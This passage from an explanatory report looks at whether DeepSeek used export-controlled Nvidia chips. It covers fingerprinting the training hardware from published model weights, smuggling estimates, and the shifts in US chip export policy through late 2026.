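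These doubts matter more for the SemiAnalysis estimate than for Wang's. A vague unit and some uncounted rented chips could plausibly explain the difference between the transcript's 10,000 and SemiAnalysis's 24,500. For Wang's figure of 50,000 H100s in January 2025 to be right, the transcript would have to be off by a factor of five or more, or DeepSeek would have to have lost most of its chips in a year.

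The fundraising weakens one argument against the claim, Luk's doubt that High-Flyer could have paid for the $1.6 billion of servers in the SemiAnalysis estimate. Liang's share of the round was 20 billion yuan, or about $2.8 billion at the exchange rate used for High-Flyer's earlier purchases. That doesn't prove he had the money in 2023 or 2024, but he was evidently much richer than the fund's disclosed hardware spending had suggested.

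### What the published weights reveal

On 12 November 2026, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, published a way to identify hardware from the models themselves in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. DeepSeek publishes its models' parameters (weights), so anyone can examine them.

Every weight needs a starting value before training begins. Software produces these values with a pseudorandom number generator, a procedure whose output looks random but depends entirely on an initial number called the seed. A GPU speeds up the job by splitting it among hundreds of thousands of parallel workers, called threads, and the number of threads depends on how many processor cores the chip has. Owen (2026), in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means*, gives the counts, at 2,048 threads a core:

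| Chips | Processor cores | Threads |
|---|---|---|
| H100 (SXM version), H200, H800 | 132 | 270,336 |
| B200, B300 (Blackwell) | 148 | 303,104 |
| GB200, GB300 (Blackwell) | 152 | 311,296 |

Owen compares the threads to people, each with a private list of numbers, filling a long row of boxes. With 48 people, the first person fills boxes 1, 49 and 97. With 40, the same person fills boxes 1, 41 and 81. The same numbers land in different boxes, so the arrangement shows how many people were writing.

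Training then overwrites most of the initial weights. Some hardly change, however, such as those reserved for words that never appeared in the training data, and many others keep a faint statistical resemblance to their starting values. DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and thread layout for the one that best reproduced these traces, then tested it on weights he had kept out of the search.

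A search that large will turn up some good matches by luck. DePue calculated that the best lucky match should reach about 8 sigma, where sigma measures how far a result stands above random variation. For the six Chinese models he linked to Blackwell, the strongest evidence ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma. He also tested the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it was correct for all 24.

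Antipov then repeated the first step on real chips for DeepSeek's V4-Flash, released in April 2026. His *Шесть нейросетей выдали тайну, которую их разработчики предпочли не раскрывать* (2026) reports that a B300 running standard software reproduced 461 of 469 selected rows of weights almost perfectly, 445 of them bit for bit, and that an H100 reproduced none.

The only other explanation DePue found was AMD's MI300X chip in an unusual configuration that used 148 or 152 of its cores. Nvidia and AMD chips round one calculation slightly differently. Of 377 values in V4-Flash where the difference would show, 363 matched Nvidia and none matched AMD. The same test was inconclusive for the larger V4-Pro, but DePue considers AMD very unlikely there too, because DeepSeek would have had to configure an entire cluster this way.

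The identification of the chips looks solid. DePue published code and sample weights so that others could rerun his comparisons, but Antipov wrote that by 16 November nobody had independently confirmed all of the conclusions. Most errors in the press coverage were overstatements. Owen notes that TechCrunch described the models as trained on the restricted chips, whereas the method identifies only the chips that generated the starting values. A company could generate those values on one machine and train on another, but this would be odd without a reason, so DePue treats the match as evidence of training on Blackwell, not proof.

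### V3, V4 and the claim of January 2025

DeepSeek-V3 matches the 132-core layout shared by the H800 and H100. This is consistent with DeepSeek having used H800s, but it can't show whether Wang named the right chip. V3's design, which works around the H800's slow links, is still the better evidence on that point. The match does count against the H20, which has fewer cores and which Baptista had listed among V3's training chips. R1 provides no further evidence because DeepSeek built it from V3's weights, so it would have inherited the same traces.

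DePue also estimated that V3's training needed 2,000 to 2,500 chips, close to the 2,048 that Zhao and colleagues reported. He multiplied the number of parameters used per token by the number of tokens and by six, then divided by the chips' speed at 35% of their rated peak. For V3 this gives about 2.6 million GPU-hours, almost exactly what DeepSeek reported for the main stage. Because the number of tokens comes from DeepSeek, the agreement shows only that the company's figures are consistent with one another.

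Both of DeepSeek's V4 models match Blackwell chips. V4-Flash matches the B200 or B300, and V4-Pro matches the GB200 or GB300. This is the first technical support for the allegations of December 2025 and February 2026. However, Nvidia's "far-fetched" comment was about smuggling, and the weights don't show where the chips were or how DeepSeek got access to them. DePue writes that his findings do not establish "whether export controls were violated". DeepSeek could have rented the chips in Southeast Asia. Nvidia sells the GB200 mainly in large liquid-cooled racks, which would be harder to take apart and smuggle than ordinary servers, so the V4-Pro match may suggest renting, but this is only a guess.

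The chip estimates for V4 are rough. DePue gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips for V4-Pro, within a range of 750 to 6,000, and 1,000 to 1,500 for V4-Flash, within a range of 250 to 4,500. Antipov gives about 3,000 for V4-Pro. A Blackwell chip computes somewhat more than twice as fast as an H100, so DePue's central estimates for the two models add up to roughly 7,000 to 10,000 H100-equivalents. DeepSeek probably didn't use one cluster for both models, because they match different chips.

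DeepSeek would have needed these chips before April 2026, when, according to the transcript, it had fewer than 10,000 H-equivalents. Adding its older H800s and A100s would put the total above that figure. DePue's central estimates may be too high, or Liang may have left out Blackwell chips that DeepSeek was renting. Liang would also have had good reason not to discuss smuggled chips with a large group of investors, so the discrepancy isn't evidence of how DeepSeek got the chips.

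None of this is strong evidence about whether DeepSeek had H100s in January 2025. Blackwell chips were only beginning to ship in quantity when Wang spoke, and DeepSeek could have found a supplier or a foreign data centre at any time in the following year. Its sudden fame gave it new reasons to look for one, and probably new offers. If DeepSeek did smuggle Blackwells in 2025, it is somewhat more likely to have smuggled H100s in 2024, since the same people would have been willing to break the same rules. But that willingness is only weak evidence of an earlier purchase, and it doesn't support the figure of 50,000.

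## What the claim implies about export controls

Within a week of Wang's interview, both supporters and opponents of export controls were citing DeepSeek. The policy implications of his claim depend on which parts are true.

### What each possible fleet would show

If DeepSeek had tens of thousands of smuggled H100s, enforcement of the export controls failed. But DeepSeek would also have needed about as many chips as American companies to match their models, so chips would matter as much as supporters of the controls had said. Supporters would naturally call for better enforcement. Opponents can answer that a ban this easy to evade costs American companies sales and achieves nothing, but that depends on whether enforcement can improve, and one case of successful smuggling isn't enough to tell.

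If DeepSeek instead bought a large fleet lawfully, as H800s in 2023 and H20s afterwards, the problem was rules that were too loose or came too late, rather than smuggling. Gregory Allen of CSIS thought this largely explained DeepSeek's success. He testified to the House science committee that the US government knew its October 2022 rules would stop sales of the A100 and H100. Officials expected Chinese customers to fall back on the V100, a much weaker chip from 2017, and assumed that Nvidia would need years to design a chip just inside the limits.

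US officials did not know that Nvidia's chips contain small electrical fuses, which let the company switch off defective parts after manufacture. Nvidia blew some of these fuses to slow the A100's links to other chips, so that it could sell the chip in China as the A800. The H800 took only minor re-engineering. Former officials told CSIS that the government understood the problem by December 2022, but it didn't close the gap until October 2023.

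IFP estimates that Chinese companies could buy H800s for nearly seven months. CSIS cites reporting by The Information that there was practically no demand for large-scale smuggling while A800s and H800s were on sale. So the loose rules kept the black market small for a time, and tightening them created demand for smuggled chips.

If DeepSeek had only a few thousand modern chips, the controls did limit its supply, but it still had enough to train a strong model. This possibility best supports the case against the controls. But DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, fast chips it could buy because of the gap in the 2022 rules. V3 shows what a good team could do with a small number of those chips, but not what the same team could have done with the chips still on sale after October 2023. DeepSeek's V4 models don't show that either, since their weights match Blackwell chips.

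It makes little sense to argue that the controls failed both because DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s and because it needed only 2,048 chips. If both numbers are right, the larger one is the better guide to how many chips a leading laboratory needs.

Proof of smuggling would not discredit DeepSeek's engineering either. The University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* calculated that the company's methods could reach the reported efficiency on 2,048 H800s, and found no technical evidence that the company had evaded the controls. It also warned that investigators struggle to infer a model's hardware from its results, and called this a gap in American capability. DePue's analysis of model weights has since narrowed that gap, but it does not help distinguish H100s from H800s.

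### The arguments of early 2025

Dario Amodei argued in his January 2025 essay that DeepSeek had made export controls more important. According to Kowatek's *Anthropic’s CEO says DeepSeek shows US export rules are working*, he judged its model close to American ones that were seven to ten months older. He also rejected the comparison between V3's $6 million and the billions that American companies were spending. According to excerpts in the LessWrong post *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train, which is several times V3's cost rather than hundreds of times. He also thought companies spend whatever they save through efficiency on training smarter models.

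Amodei's main argument rested on a forecast that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027 and require millions of chips. If China couldn't get those chips, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a while. On this view, it hardly matters whether DeepSeek had 2,000 chips or 50,000, because both numbers are far below a million and the controls only have to work at the larger scale. The LessWrong post objected that China could steal the first such models almost immediately. A commenter replied that China would probably still lack the chips to run enough copies. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, so Amodei, like Wang, had a commercial interest in his conclusion.

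Others drew the opposite lesson. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up China's progress by pushing its engineers to use limited computing power more efficiently. It added that overly broad controls could cost American companies sales while doing little for American leadership. Angela Zhang, a law professor quoted by CSIS, likewise called China's efficiency gains "a direct response" to the restrictions.

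Allen accepts that the H800's limits steered DeepSeek towards particular ways of saving computation. But he argues that every leading laboratory was trying to cut its computing costs, and that High-Flyer was obsessed with efficient computing before there were any controls. He also asks how far China would have got without the controls, at a time when xAI was running 200,000 H100s in one cluster. This is the right comparison, though nobody can test it. DeepSeek did better than people expected, but that doesn't show it did better than it would have with more chips.

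On lost sales, Allen replies that Nvidia was selling every chip it could get made, so each one that did not go to China went to a customer elsewhere, usually in the United States. This is a good answer as long as the shortage lasts.

Nvidia argues that tighter controls would give the Chinese market to Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, and so help to pay for a rival. Comments by Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, in February 2025 lend this some support. According to CSIS, he told President Xi Jinping that his worries about domestic chip production had eased and that he was leading more than 2,000 companies towards 70% self-sufficiency by 2028. But IFP reports that Huawei also used shell companies to buy over two million advanced chip dies (processors not yet packaged for use) made by the Taiwanese company TSMC, in breach of US controls. Stricter enforcement would have slowed Huawei's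 progress in replacing Nvidia.

Liang didn't think the controls had helped DeepSeek. In July 2024 he said his problem was bans on chip shipments, not money. CSIS cites him as saying that the restrictions forced Chinese companies to use two to four times as much computing for the same results, which it attributes to training on H800s. That seems high for V3, whose engineers designed around the slow links. The unconfirmed transcript of his 2026 meeting with investors is more mixed, since he puts much of the blame on a shortage of data. Still, DeepSeek was apparently using Blackwells by then, and it would have had much less reason to seek them out if Chinese chips had been an adequate replacement.

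### How much smuggling there was

In early 2025, neither side had a good estimate of how many restricted chips were reaching China. *Diversion and resale*, published by the research institute Epoch AI in April 2026, puts the total smuggled through the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's AI computing power.

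Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. The first estimate started from indictments and press investigations, which together allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or missing by the end of 2025. Epoch lowered this number to account for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. It assumed that about a quarter of diverted chips are detected, with a range of 10% to 80%. The second estimate multiplied the number of black-market sellers in China by their likely yearly sales, then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. The medians were 530,000 and 700,000 respectively. This agreement is only mildly reassuring, because some cases appear in both calculations and both rely on guesses about what investigators missed.

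Most of this smuggling took place in 2025, after Wang spoke. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2024 is 159,000 H100-equivalents. CSIS knew of no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before October 2023. The table compares the number of H100s that SemiAnalysis and Wang attributed to DeepSeek with Epoch AI's range for 2024.

| H100s attributed to DeepSeek | Share of low estimate (64,000) | Share of median (159,000) | Share of high estimate (419,000) |
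|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (SemiAnalysis) | 16% | 6% | 2% |
| 50,000 (Wang) | 78% | 31% | 12% |

Ten thousand chips is a believable share for one rich and ambitious buyer. If DeepSeek had 50,000, it would have taken nearly a third of the chips smuggled into China that year, more than Chinese companies many times its size, unless the true total was near the top of the estimated range.

Two cases account for almost 90% of the alleged volume. In one, US prosecutors charged several people at the American server maker Supermicro with diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips through an intermediary company. The indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth of servers to China, shipped in April and May 2025. In the other, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, according to press reports that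 Epoch AI cites. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the missing 50,000 went to China.

The resemblance to Wang's number is a coincidence. Epoch AI assumes that about half the Supermicro chips and 80% of the missing Megaspeed chips were Blackwells, not H100s. The largest of the other cases involves about 10,000 H100s, and one involving 1,776 H100s led to a plea deal. DeepSeek does not appear in Epoch AI's case lists, which cover sellers and intermediaries rather than final users.

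The Washington research group C4ADS (2026) published a firmer but far smaller count in September. In Chinese government records, it found 56 restricted Nvidia chips that universities and research institutes had bought between July 2025 and January 2026. In trade data, it found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that had passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia since 2023. At the universities' average price of about $30,000 a chip, those shipments would have held around 450 chips. C4ADS counted only chips explicitly named in the documents and thought the true volume was almost certainly higher. Even so, with only about 500 chips documented, most of Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 is inference.

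SemiAnalysis has since published a higher estimate, that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). An H100 draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the server and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts would power about a million H100s. The total in H100-equivalents would be higher if many of the chips were Blackwells.

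With a black market this large, DeepSeek could have found H100s, and smuggling becomes somewhat more likely for any Chinese AI company. But there were evidently many other buyers, so the missing chips can be explained without DeepSeek. The estimates are more of a problem for Amodei's argument, because he was relying on the controls to keep millions of chips out of China and the top of Epoch AI's range is already 1.6 million. Those chips are presumably spread among many owners, though, and gathering them into one cluster would be much harder than importing them.

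### Policy since January 2025

US policy moved in more than one direction after Wang's interview. In April 2025 the government began requiring a licence for the H20. By then, according to Epoch AI, China had imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, with the combined computing speed of about 220,000 H100s. IFP had cited DeepSeek's rise in arguing for a ban, and wrote that H800s and H20s made up the vast majority of the chips behind V3 and R1, although DeepSeek has reported training both on H800s. The House committee's report on DeepSeek also came out that April. It is unclear whether either influenced the decision. The violation that the government raised with Nvidia concerned the rule on supercomputers.

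Becher writes in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that the Trump administration let H20 sales resume three months later. The Financial Times reported that smugglers brought more than $1 billion worth of AI chips into China during those three months. After the U.S. allowed sales again, the Chinese government restricted H20 imports itself. This complicates Nvidia's argument about Huawei, because relaxing American controls did not reopen the market.

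In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers and pay 25% of the proceeds to the United States, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). A rule in January 2026 provided for case-by-case review of licence applications. The H200 is a Hopper chip with the H100's computing speed and better memory, so the US government was willing to license a better chip than the H100s Wang had accused DeepSeek of hiding a year earlier. IBTimes UK reported that Amodei likened the approval to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. ABC News links the change to Trump's October summit with Xi, not to DeepSeek, and Moolenaar's letter about DeepSeek came after the decision.

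Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the third quarter of its 2026 reporting, then stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers remote access, the main lawful explanation for DeepSeek's reported "access" to H100s. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use the chips to provide large amounts of computing to companies with headquarters or a parent in China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s, well below the size of a cluster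 like V3's.

Data centres that already provide more than this have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also extends licence requirements to five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, because of the risk of diversion. Morrison Foerster says the rule makes "contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier remote-access arrangements, so the common view that renting H100s abroad was lawful in 2024 may face a challenge.

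On 12 November, three days before the Commerce Department's export office announced this rule, DePue published his evidence that DeepSeek had used Blackwells. His evidence probably didn't prompt the rule, since officials are unlikely to have drafted such a detailed one in three days. In its announcement, BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to prevent buyers from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions, and didn't mention DeepSeek.

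Three bills were also close to passing in early December 2026. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that congressional leaders had agreed to attach them to the annual defence bill, and that Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed on 3 December. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would restrict the equipment that China needs to make its own. *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) said lawmakers and campaigners attributed the momentum to reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had a relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence agent. It is harder to show that DeepSeek contributed to the momentum.

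Nvidia was still lobbying against the chip provisions in September, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026). *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (Stepansky, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company announced support for congressional limits on chip transfers and for new identity and location checks on users of rented chips. Three days later, Huang acknowledged to senators that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. A year earlier, Nvidia had called the report of Blackwell smuggling for DeepSeek far-fetched.

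The third bill, the Chip Security Act, would require inspections, company declarations or location signals to establish where exported chips are. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called such tracking "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster said Nvidia's staff had privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible* (2026). Tracking new exports could help test a future accusation like Wang's, but it would not reveal where the H100s smuggled in 2024 went.
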